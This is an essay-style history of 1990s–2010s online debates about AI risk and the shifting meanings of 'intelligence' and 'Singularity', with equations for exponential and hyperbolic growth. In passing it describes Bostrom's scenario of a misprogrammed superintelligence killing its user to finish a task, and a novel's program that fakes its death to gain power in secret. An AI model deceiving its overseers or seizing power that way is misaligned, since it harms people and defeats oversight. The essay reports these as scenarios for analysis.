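# Disputes over the words "intelligence" and "Singularity" in early AI risk debates, and the shared glossaries proposed in response

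## Who was arguing about AI risk before 2013, and where?

From the mid-1990s to the early 2010s, a loose network of programmers, philosophers, economists and science fiction readers argued online about what would happen if people built machines smarter than themselves. Many of them thought such machines might wipe out humanity. No academic field yet studied the question, so they worked on it in essays, email lists and blog comments. They often misunderstood each other, in large part because they used the words "intelligence" and "Singularity" inconsistently. "Intelligence" could change meaning between an argument and the reply to it, and "Singularity", a disputed name for a future break caused by technology, had several incompatible meanings. Over the same years, some participants wrote FAQs, glossaries and wiki pages that defined the terms, though settling disputes over words was not always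 their stated reason.

### The Extropians list and SL4

Most of these people met through transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intellect. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word in 1957, but *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) credits the first definition in the modern sense to Max More, who had moved from Britain to California. More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. ("Extropy" was coined as the opposite of entropy.) The institute ran conferences, but its email list mattered more. Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran the Singularity Institute and posted online as lukeprog, dates the start of the Extropians list to 1991 in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012).

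Several of the people who dominate the later arguments were on the list. Robin Hanson had worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA before retraining as an economist. Anders Sandberg was a neuroscience student in Sweden. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, joined in 1995, and Eliezer Yudkowsky was posting as a teenager at about the same time. Bostrom remembers the quality of postings as "varied (putting it mildly)", but thinks the best exchanges were ahead of anything in print. He was a participant, so his praise may be too generous.

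Vernor Vinge, a computer science professor and novelist, gave the Extropians list one of its main subjects, the "singularity". He had been giving talks on it since the 1980s and wrote an essay about it in 1993. In September 1998 Hanson organised a debate about it on the list.

By then some subscribers wanted a different kind of list. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, recorded three standing complaints about the Extropians: too little talk of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many low-quality posts. He offered a new list in response, and hoped it would attract "Internet tycoons or science-fiction authors or AI researchers". A longer-lasting offshoot, SL4, followed. One early member recalls in *My recollection of how this all got started* that Yudkowsky held that most people cannot think clearly about a technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they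 already accept. SL4, short for Shock Level 4, was for the most shocking material, above all artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of tasks a human mind can. LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong* puts the start of SL4 at around 2001, but the *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to 6 February 2000.

In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to give transhumanism an academically respectable form. The association published an online scholarly journal. People who had learned the subject on the same mailing list were now writing for different readers.

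### Two institutes and two blogs

In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, after talks with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel at a gathering in May. It first aimed to build advanced AI and make it safe. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) describes its later shift from trying to build such AI to focusing on its dangers, though the exact timing is unclear. For years the institute did little except support Yudkowsky's research. From 2006 it also ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that attracted technologists and donors, and in 2011 Muehlhauser became its executive director.

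The Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. Singularity University, a separate organisation, had acquired the Singularity Summit the month before, and MIRI (2013) explained that the two bodies had agreed on the change to avoid brand confusion. Researchers had also told the institute that they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". Neither reason concerned the meaning of "Singularity", though the second concerned the word's reputation.

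The academic counterpart was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. AI was not its main focus in its early years. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, describes an early staff of three salaried researchers besides the director, paid largely to study the ethics of human enhancement and under pressure to publish conventional academic papers. AI was one of several topics at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky spoke. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its AI chapter grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011.

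Overcoming Bias, a group blog about rationality, began in November 2006 with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main writers. An early list of contributors also included Bostrom, Sandberg and the programmer Hal Finney. All five had been on the old Extropians list. Yudkowsky posted almost daily. According to the LessWrong Wiki, he had grown frustrated with people on SL4 who could not reason in ways he found obvious, had tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence), and had decided that training better reasoners had to come before solving the AI problem. In February 2009 he moved his posts to a new community site, LessWrong, where readers could publish their own posts and vote on others'. Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. LessWrong drew some of its first users from SL4 and had over 15,000 page views a day at its peak.

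### What they meant by "AI risk"

In these circles, "AI risk" meant the danger that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. This was narrower than the current meaning, which also covers biased software and lost jobs. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave the definition that lasted, which is that a risk is existential if the bad outcome would destroy intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by sorting risks by how many people they affect and how severely. A global recession affects everyone but people recover from it, while a genocide is final for its victims but local. An existential risk is both global and final, so even a world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, because humanity could rebuild.

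Bostrom's definition uses "risk" in a subjective sense. If people cannot rule out an outcome on the evidence they have, it is a real risk for them, even if physics later shows that it was impossible. His example is the worry before the first atomic test that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. So someone who called AI an existential risk was not necessarily predicting a disaster. The definition also includes the word "potential", and Bostrom counted it as an existential disaster if humanity survived but never developed beyond the present human condition. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) describes the first wave of research on existential risk as resting on an explicitly transhumanist worldview, and this part of the definition supports that description. A reader with no interest in becoming posthuman would define "catastrophe" differently.

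AI comes fourth in Bostrom's rough ranking of the ways humanity might go suddenly extinct, below the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. He called the scenario "badly programmed superintelligence", in which people build a machine far cleverer than themselves and make a mistake about its goals. In his example, they ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine does this without malice, because its goal leaves out something people care about and it is capable enough to achieve that goal.

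*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counted social skills and general wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. A machine that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays. A company or the scientific community does not qualify either, because neither is a single intellect and both do worse than one human brain at many things. Bostrom's example is that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The definition does not explain "smarter", and it leaves open whether the mind is conscious and whether it runs on a computer or on cultured brain tissue.

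"Takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far greater ability, which may be fast (a "hard" takeoff) or gradual (a "soft" one). Bostrom discussed both the speed of takeoff and the separate question of when human-level AI would arrive. To estimate when it would arrive, he compared computers with the brain, which he put at between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. If processor speed kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, the best supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between about 2015 and 2024. Software might take longer, but he thought there was a case for expecting superintelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century.

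The speed of takeoff mattered because people could watch an AI go wrong and correct the next one in a soft takeoff, but might get no second chance after a serious mistake in a hard one. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) considered the faster case a real possibility, with human-level AI leading "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond any human. Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff and Hanson a more gradual one, and they debated the question at length on Overcoming Bias in late 2008.

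### Why the words would not hold still

There was no text that everyone in the debate had read. A definition might appear in an essay on a personal website, a three-year-old email, or the middle of a comment thread. Even the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, who knew each other's views well, was a chain of short blog posts. In the book that later collected them, the two exchange nine preliminary posts before the main debate begins, so a reader who started at the tenth would have missed most of the groundwork. Hanson had already complained, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, that conversations about the Singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it critically.

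Old arguments were also hard to look up. The first years of the Extropians list were private by agreement among the subscribers, so outsiders could not check how anyone had first used a term. Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, at first said the public record began in 1998. Wei Dai, who ran his own mailing list, replied that the archive also held posts from 1996 and 1997, and Muehlhauser conceded that he had probably got the year wrong. Dai had also noticed that a setting on the host site kept search engines out, so none of the posts showed up in Google. In April 2012 he put up a copy that Google could index.

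Meanwhile, new people kept arriving. Many transhumanists of the mid-1990s first met the ideas on the Extropians list itself, so beginners learned what the words meant in the same place where experts argued. SL4 tried to keep the two apart. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) invited members to the list's first live chat and warned them that it might be moderated, because SL4 was for advanced topics and not for going over the basics again. Such a rule spares regulars some tedium but doesn't help newcomers who have picked up a different meaning elsewhere. The basics still came up in 2004, when the Singularity Institute published its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, nearly four years after its founding and featured "What is the Singularity?"

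In an established field, journals and textbooks help settle what terms mean, because an author has to cite earlier definitions and a referee can object to a careless one. Early writers on AI risk had almost nothing to cite. Bostrom's papers of 1998 and 2002 appeared in journals, but they were exceptions. In March 2012 the Singularity Institute had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming for that year than it had published from 2001 through 2011. As late as January 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were no major works on the subject. That was too strong, since the statistician I. J. Good, for one, had been writing about it since 1959. But because Yudkowsky believed he had no predecessors, he made up his own vocabulary. His book-length *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) uses "supergoals" and "subgoals" where philosophers would have written "final" and "instrumental"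 goals, and it never mentions utility functions, the standard way in economics and AI to represent what an agent wants.

Burden credits the online communities and research centres of the 2000s with more standardised terminology. This is plausible for the terms that Bostrom defined in papers, but standardisation is harder to see on the email lists from the first half of the decade.

Much of the vocabulary and many of the scenarios came from stories. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which the robots destroy humanity. Lukeprog's timeline of new ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk has thirteen dated entries up to 1993, four of which draw on a play or a work of fiction. One of these is Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), about a program that fakes its own death to gain power in secret. Yudkowsky reported that he found his life's work on a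 single page of Vinge's *True Names and Other Dangers*, a book of stories. Novelists don't have to define their terms, so readers infer meanings from the story. The link to fiction also hurt the subject's reputation. One commenter on Muehlhauser's history of the field, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, asked him to describe Vinge as a professor of computer science as well as a novelist, because "straight out of science fiction" was a major reason people gave for dismissing the subject. Ray Kurzweil's bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) reached people who had never heard of SL4, and they brought his usage into the debates.

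### Outline, 1993 to 2013

- **1993:** Vinge publishes his essay on the Singularity.
- **1996:** Yudkowsky, aged 17, writes "Staring into the Singularity".
- **1998:** Bostrom and Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association. Hanson runs his debate on Vinge's concept, which ends with two weeks of open discussion on the Extropians list (6–20 September).
- **2000:** SL4 begins in February. Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute in July.
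- **2002:** Bostrom publishes *Existential Risks*.
- **2005:** Bostrom founds FHI. Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near*.
- **2006:** The Singularity Institute holds its first Singularity Summit. Overcoming Bias opens in November.
- **2008:** Hanson and Yudkowsky debate takeoff on Overcoming Bias in November and December.
- **2009:** LessWrong opens in February, and its wiki follows on 12 March.
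- **2011:** FHI holds its first AI conference in January. Muehlhauser takes over the Singularity Institute.
- **2012:** Muehlhauser proposes a scholarly wiki on AI risk. Singularity University acquires the Summit in December.
- **2013:** The Singularity Institute announces its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on 30 January.

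## How did "Singularity" come to mean several different things?

"Singularity" was a technical word in mathematics and physics before anyone applied it to AI. In mathematics, it is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for example because its value goes to infinity. In physics, the best-known singularity is the centre of a black hole, where general relativity gives infinite values and physicists can no longer use it to work out what happens. The nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell also wrote of "singular points", and Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes one of his examples, a rock balanced on a mountainside. A tiny push decides which way the rock falls, so nobody can predict where it will land. Writers on the future have used "Singularity" for three different things: infinite growth, the breakdown of a theory and the failure of prediction.

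### From von Neumann to Vinge

The earliest known use of "singularity" for a break in human history is in an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann. His friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Ulam wrote only one sentence about this, and he did not mention machines smarter than people or say who had used the word. Ulam (1957) had also told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that he wrote his first draft in haste to meet a deadline, so the sentence is weak evidence of von Neumann's exact words.

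"Essential singularity" has a precise meaning that both men knew. Near such a point, a function comes arbitrarily close to every value instead of approaching a single value or infinity. If Ulam meant this literally, he was describing a future that people cannot predict rather than progress without limit, but he may equally have meant it as a loose metaphor.

I. J. Good had a different idea, which he called an "explosion." In an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he said it would occur once people had a machine good enough to design a better one. He turned this into a short argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent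 machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

I. J. Good thought the step from human-level to ultraintelligent machines would be short. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since people could already make human brains by having children. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He did not call this a singularity, and his argument does not depend on the general pace of technology. But even if a machine could design a better one, the next improvement might be smaller or harder to make. If each new design brought only half the gain of the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first.

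Vernor Vinge linked the word "Singularity" to smarter-than-human machines. The earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity* is his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*. Vinge calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then pass far beyond human understanding. He compared this to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was writing partly about a problem for novelists, since he thought nobody could write a realistic story set more than a century ahead without adding a nuclear war to hold progress back. In his own *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), according to the SF Encyclopedia, the characters sleep through the period when the rest of humanity vanishes,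 and Vinge only implies that a Singularity took place.

A black hole suggests two different reasons why the future might be hard to know. According to the Long Now Foundation, light disappears from view at the event horizon, while the laws of science break down at the singularity, which lies at the centre. Vinge compared the future to the centre, so his point was that our theories of how the world works would fail. His view was later named "event horizon", which suggests something weaker, because physicists expect their laws to hold at a large black hole's horizon even though no information gets out.

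Vinge's 1993 essay, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, gave the word its wide audience and contains nearly every sense that people later argued over. Vinge began with the acceleration of technology, then said that minds smarter than humans would cause the coming break. These might be AI programs, computer networks that "wake up", people closely linked to computers, or people with biologically improved brains. Such minds would speed up progress and create still smarter minds on a shorter timescale. At that point, he wrote, "our old models must be discarded".

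Vinge wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", but later in the same essay he gave its essence as "the intellectual runaway". It is hard to tell which was the definition. A superhuman mind that could not improve itself would fit the first description but not the second. He also called the change "an exponential runaway", though exponential growth never reaches infinity.

Vinge thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress, without superhuman minds, and that Good had understood the runaway process but ignored its most disturbing consequences. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and Vinge (2010) kept those dates. He also wrote in 1993 that if the Singularity did not happen, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because people could not automate its design.

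### How the meaning drifted

Other writers soon used the word without referring to smarter-than-human minds. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes Marc Stiegler's story *The Gentle Seduction* (1989), in which a character credits the idea to "Vernor and Vinge" and explains the Singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that trying to keep up overwhelms people. This meaning is closer to Ulam's sentence than to Vinge's column. The Extropians' FAQ later listed the story among ten books that covered the basics of their thought, so some newcomers may have learned the word from it.

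*Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Krieger, Forste and colleagues, gave yet another definition, based on a feedback loop. A new technology such as agriculture supports a larger population, and more people have more ideas, so the next technology arrives sooner. But progress must slow down as it nears physical limits such as the speed of light, so there must be a time when it is fastest. The FAQ called this inflection point the Singularity because it happens only once. It noted that Vinge instead meant a horizon past which nobody can say anything useful, and that such a horizon should move forward as time passes.

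The same FAQ gave 2035 as the most common guess for the Singularity's "near edge". The supporting calculation put the human brain at about 50,000 times the raw power of the computers that one engineer's salary could buy. Performance for a given price was doubling every two years, so computers would catch up in about 32 years. This estimates when machine brainpower would start to add a lot to human brainpower, but the FAQ had just defined the Singularity as the moment of fastest progress, which could come much later.

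Anders Sandberg noticed the problem early. Transhuman Page's *The Singularity*, which he maintained, told readers "There is no clear definition" and gave both the FAQ's sense and the more usual one of change too fast to imagine. Yet he also mixed senses himself. In one of his definitions, reproduced in Nanotechnology Now's *Singularity*, human development speeds up enormously "so that nothing beyond that time can reliably be conceived". This definition attributes the unpredictability to speed, whereas Vinge attributed it to someone smarter than us making the decisions.

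In July 2001 Harvey Newstrom, a subscriber to the Extropians list, asked whether anyone else remembered an earlier, more generic meaning of "Singularity". Sandberg (2001) joked that Newstrom must come from a parallel universe in which Vinge was mainly interested in intelligence amplification, or using technology to make people smarter. The joke had some basis, because in 1993 Vinge thought amplification was very likely an easier way to reach superhuman minds than AI.

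Yudkowsky (2001) joined the discussion by reposting a letter he had published in March 2000 in *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a magazine for programmers. Swaine, a columnist for the magazine, had defined the Singularity by the rapid pace of change and by steeply rising graphs of computing power. Yudkowsky replied that this was not the historical meaning. By his account, "singularity" first referred to a mathematical function going to infinity, and then to the centre of a black hole. Vinge used the black hole as a metaphor for the failure of prediction, and later writers brought back the idea of infinity.

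According to the letter, the infinities came back in two ways. Some people drew graphs to find the Singularity's date, working out when computers would match the brain's processing power or when engineers could build things atom by atom. Others, including Yudkowsky, asked what would happen afterwards and "half-seriously" suggested that intelligence would go to infinity. People then conflated the two and counted any graph that goes to infinity as a sign of the Singularity. Yudkowsky's example was world population, which fitted a curve reaching infinity in 2029 but had nothing to do with smarter minds.

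Yudkowsky explains how the confusion arose, but he was too quick to tell Swaine that his usage was wrong. Yudkowsky wrote that Vinge was the first to use the word about the future, but Ulam had used it for accelerating technology 25 years before Vinge's *Omni* column. Ulam's sense is much closer to Swaine's.

Ray Kurzweil then made the acceleration sense famous. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he described a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. LessWrong's wiki gives his predicted date as 2045. His argument rests on what he called the law of accelerating returns. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes the reasoning. Under this law, people use the methods from one stage of technology to create the next, and success attracts more money and effort, so growth accelerates.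 When one method, such as shrinking transistors, reaches its limit, another replaces it and the acceleration continues.

Kurzweil's book uses the term in more than one sense, since he also expected AI far beyond human ability and his remarks on prediction resemble Vinge's. But his case depended on trend lines, so readers who met the idea there had good reason to think "the Singularity" meant a curve. Bostrom later named Vinge's essay and Kurzweil's writings as the main steps in the idea's spread.

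### When does growth become infinite?

Whether growth reaches infinity depends on a small difference between two equations. Here x is the level of technology, x₀ is its level at the start, t is the time elapsed, k is a positive constant, and dx/dt is the rate at which x is growing.

Suppose first that technology grows in proportion to its own level:

dx/dt = kx

The solution is x = x₀e<sup>kt</sup>, which is exponential growth. Every doubling takes the same time, about 0.69/k. The level becomes enormous but is finite on every date. The curve has no special moment, and the apparent bend where it turns upwards moves with the scale of the graph. Anyone who wants to date a Singularity on an exponential curve must therefore choose a threshold, such as a computer matching a brain.

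Now suppose that the growth rate depends on the square of the level:

dx/dt = kx²

Dividing both sides by x² shows that 1/x falls at the constant rate k, so 1/x = 1/x₀ − kt. It reaches zero at t = 1/(k·x₀), when x becomes infinite. This is hyperbolic growth, and it does have a special date. With x₀ = 1 and k = 0.1 per year, that date is year 10. At year 5, the exponential curve has reached 1.65 and the hyperbolic one 2, which would be hard to tell apart in rough historical data. At year 9 they are at 2.46 and 10, and at year 9.9 they are at 2.69 and 100.

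Yudkowsky's letter gave a reason why AI might produce the second kind of growth. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research. Then AIs running on those computers take over. The first doubling takes two years, but afterwards the researchers think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After n doublings, 4 − 4/2<sup>n</sup> years have passed. After ten, the computers are 1,024 times as fast and about 34 hours of the four years remain. Infinitely many doublings fit into the four years, so speed passes every finite level before the four years end. The doublings match dx/dt = kx², where x is speed, x₀ is the starting speed, and k·x₀ equals a quarter per year. One factor of x comes from each doubling building on the current speed, and the other from the researchers themselves speeding up.

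The result depends on every doubling taking the same amount of thinking. If each doubling needed twice as much thinking as the last, the researchers' extra speed would only offset the extra work, so every doubling would again take two years and growth would be exponential. The series also leaves out anything that faster thinking cannot speed up, such as building a factory or waiting for an experiment.

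Sandberg puts both equations into one general form, dx/dt = gx<sup>φ</sup>, where g is a constant. When φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When φ is above 1, x becomes infinite at a finite date. Even φ = 1.1 is enough, though if x₀ = 1 and g = 0.1, x becomes infinite in year 100, compared with year 10 for φ = 2. So the argument depends on whether the rate of discovery rises slightly more than in proportion to existing knowledge, which is hard to measure.

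In a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil doubted that anyone could justify an exponent above 1. He preferred double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, because it is faster than exponential growth but still finite on every date. Sandberg criticized Kurzweil's assumption that computing resources grow at their own steady rate, whatever people learn. If new knowledge also increased those resources, the model would again reach infinity in a finite time.

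The economists Hakenes and Irmen held that infinite knowledge in a finite time is impossible, and so rejected every φ above 1 in the general equation. Sandberg objected that a model can describe the present and near future well and fail later. Physicists still use Newton's theory of gravity although it also produces infinities. He is right that producing an infinity is not enough reason to dismiss a model. If we add a ceiling K, growth under dx/dt = kx²(1 − x/K) is almost hyperbolic until x gets close to K, and then levels off. Technology could still change the world long before the ceiling mattered.

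In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years. The curve went to infinity on 13 November 2026, a date that has now arrived. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that in the 1970s and 1980s the equation did better than many demographers' projections. Population growth then fell behind the curve around 1993, though Sandberg puts the departure at about 1970. Despite its long fit to past data, the equation failed once people had fewer children, and the birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

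Only one sense of "Singularity" requires a literal infinity, the claim that progress itself becomes infinite on some date. Sandberg thought that few people, if any, found this plausible, and he complained that the word had led critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Accelerating change requires only exponential growth. An intelligence explosion requires a large, fast rise, but the rise can stop at physical limits. The event horizon requires no growth curve, since a single mind that people cannot predict would be enough. The inflection point rules out infinity, because in its simplest model, dx/dt = rx(K − x), where r is a constant, growth is fastest when x is half of K and then slows. Vinge himself claimed only that the speed-up would have "the appearance of" a vertical rise, in a reply that Hal Finney quotes in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*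 (1998).

### Two early attempts to sort the senses

By 1998 Sandberg had separated three versions. In the Transcension, people change themselves into something completely different and unknowable. The Inflection Point, described in the FAQ, is the moment when progress stops speeding up. The Prediction Horizon, or Wall, is the date after which things become too strange for us to understand. The Wall resembles the Transcension, but it is a claim only about our ignorance and not about what will happen to us.

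Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous version because it stops discussion. People say that nobody can predict anything after the Singularity and then ask nothing further, much as a believer might say that an event was the will of God. The idea can also make the future seem like destiny and leave people feeling helpless. This worry is still reasonable, but his list doesn't include Good's feedback loop of machines designing better machines as a separate version.

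Bostrom drew up a different list of three for Hanson's 1998 debate. "Verticality" is a time when technology develops extremely fast. "Superintelligence" is the creation of minds far beyond human ones. "Unpredictability" is a point beyond which people can predict almost nothing. Bostrom thought Vinge believed all three but had not made clear whether all three belonged to the definition. Suppose that progress becomes extremely fast and superintelligence arrives, but people turn out to have predicted the results fairly well. Either there was no Singularity, or there was one and Vinge had been wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but wanted it settled so that people would not talk past one another. (In the same debate, Vinge (1998) reduced his view to two claims, that superhuman intelligence is plausible and that progress under it would be harder to understand.)

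Bostrom's list works better than Sandberg's because each item can be true while the others are false. His example was advanced nanotechnology, which would let people build things atom by atom. If it came without superintelligence, he expected very fast progress but no Singularity, because human engineers would still need years to design complicated machines.

Bostrom also argued that Unpredictability should not be part of the definition. It is the claim that we cannot know anything about the future after the Singularity, which is much stronger than the claim that we know little about it now. If it were true, nobody would have a reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because nobody could tell what would help. Bostrom thought some predictions were possible. A superintelligence would probably spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light, and if there were several competing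 ones, we could use economics to predict something about their behavior. If its builders gave it their own values, we could predict roughly what it would do with the world from those values. The last prediction is the least secure because, as Bostrom admitted, it fails if the builders make a serious mistake about the values.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) grouped arguments about the Singularity into three schools, whereas Bostrom had classified possible events. Yudkowsky gave each school a "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim."

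| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil, John Smart) | Technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies such as AI will arrive. |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from anything before. | Only a mind at least as smart as a superhuman one could know what it would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. |
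| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Intelligence produces technology. If technology can improve intelligence, the result is a feedback loop. | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process quickly reaches superintelligence. |

The strong claim for the intelligence explosion compares it to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 more, then 100 improvements lead to 90, then 81, and the process dies out after about 1,000 in total. If each leads to 1.1 more, the numbers grow until something outside the process stops them. An explosion therefore requires an average above one, a condition that Good's argument lacked. Yudkowsky gave no measurement to show that this condition is met.

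Yudkowsky said that the three core claims support each other while the strong claims "tend to contradict each other". He is right about the core claims if "support" means that each makes the others more likely. Accelerating technology would bring smarter minds sooner. The feedback loop needs smarter minds, and the loop gives a reason to expect a very strange future. But none of the claims requires the others. Muehlhauser and Salamon argued for an intelligence explosion without assuming that Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) would continue, or that AI progress would accelerate. People might also build one generation of superhuman minds and find the next too hard to design, and then Vinge's break would come without an explosion.

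The three schools' strong claims conflict only on some readings. Yudkowsky's example was someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. Those predictions contradict the event horizon claim, because they describe a world run by minds the forecaster cannot understand. They also contradict the intelligence explosion claim, since progress should no longer follow the old curve once machines do the research. But all three schools could accept a forecast that used exponential curves only to predict when such AI will arrive.

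Yudkowsky did not spell out the clash between the event horizon and the intelligence explosion, but it follows from the word "absolutely". If people can predict absolutely nothing about the world after smarter-than-human minds exist, they cannot predict that those minds will rapidly produce superintelligence. The claim can be softened using Yudkowsky's own example. He wrote that nobody could know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move without playing at its level. A weaker player could still predict that Deep Blue would probably win. If the event horizon only prevents people from predicting the particular actions of smarter minds, it is compatible with an intelligence explosion.

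Vinge also probably did not believe the strong claim that Yudkowsky attributed to him, that the future after the Singularity is absolutely unpredictable. In 1993 he offered guesses about that period, including human extinction and a world where humanlike minds do narrow jobs inside larger ones. He also advised readers on how to make such guesses. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a humanlike mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which would be better in kind, and thought strong superhumanity was the better basis for guessing.

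Yudkowsky left the inflection point off his list because, he said, it was a definition without an argument. This is only half fair, because the FAQ did argue that progress feeds on itself, that physical limits will slow it, and that it must therefore have a fastest moment. But the FAQ did not establish any consequence, since the peak could be gentle or could end the human era. Yudkowsky also complained of a fourth meaning, "Apocalyptism", used by people who had heard only that some nerds expected something huge to happen.

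His own usage had changed by then. In the *Dr. Dobb's Journal* letter he had said that "Singularity" really meant the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting failure of prediction. In 2007 he still called the event horizon the original meaning, but listed himself under the intelligence explosion.

### Nine senses, and what would refute them

Sandberg's 2009 overview expanded the list to nine senses, lettered A to I. He thought the three main groups were accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky had suggested, but he wanted to match each sense with the mathematical models proposed for it. *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)* (Sandberg, 2011) kept the same nine. The table lists them in his order, with the last column worked out from the definitions.

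| Sense | What it predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, along a curve that people can extend. | Percentage growth rates fall for decades across the main technologies. |
| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology shortens the time needed to develop the next. | Tools keep improving, but development times do not fall. |
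| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds rapidly build still smarter ones. | Smarter-than-human minds work on improving themselves, but each gain is harder than the last and progress stays slow. |
| D. Emergence of superintelligence | A mind far beyond the best humans in nearly every field comes to exist. | Someone finds a limit on intelligence close to the human level. A missed date refutes only a forecast that named the date. |
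| E. Event horizon (Sandberg's "prediction horizon") | People today cannot predict what happens afterwards. | Detailed forecasts made beforehand turn out mostly right. |
| F. Phase transition | Society or life takes on a new form, such as posthumans or a global superorganism. | Technology becomes far more powerful, but people and institutions keep their basic form. |
| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings larger gains and more instability, until a crisis changes how the system works. | Systems become much more connected without becoming less stable. |
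| H. Inflection point | Progress reaches a top speed and then slows. | Progress keeps speeding up even close to the supposed limits. |
| I. Infinite progress | Some quantity becomes infinite on a finite date. | The date passes and the quantity is still finite. |

Some of these ideas are much easier to test than others. A graph of past growth can support or undermine the idea of accelerating change. Sandberg noted that such a graph probably can't be used to test an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, because both depend on minds that do not yet exist. The phase transition is the hardest to refute, since people can disagree about what counts as a new form of society.

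Sandberg added that any of the nine senses might be local, affecting one machine or a small group, or global, affecting the whole economy. Each might also take place over hours or centuries. Two people could therefore agree on sense C and still imagine very different events.

Some models in the overview involve no acceleration. In the simplest, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a steady rate. People barely notice differences between weak machines, so for years there seems to be no progress. Then machines pass through the narrow range of human intelligence and appear to leap ahead. Sandberg counted this model under senses D and F.

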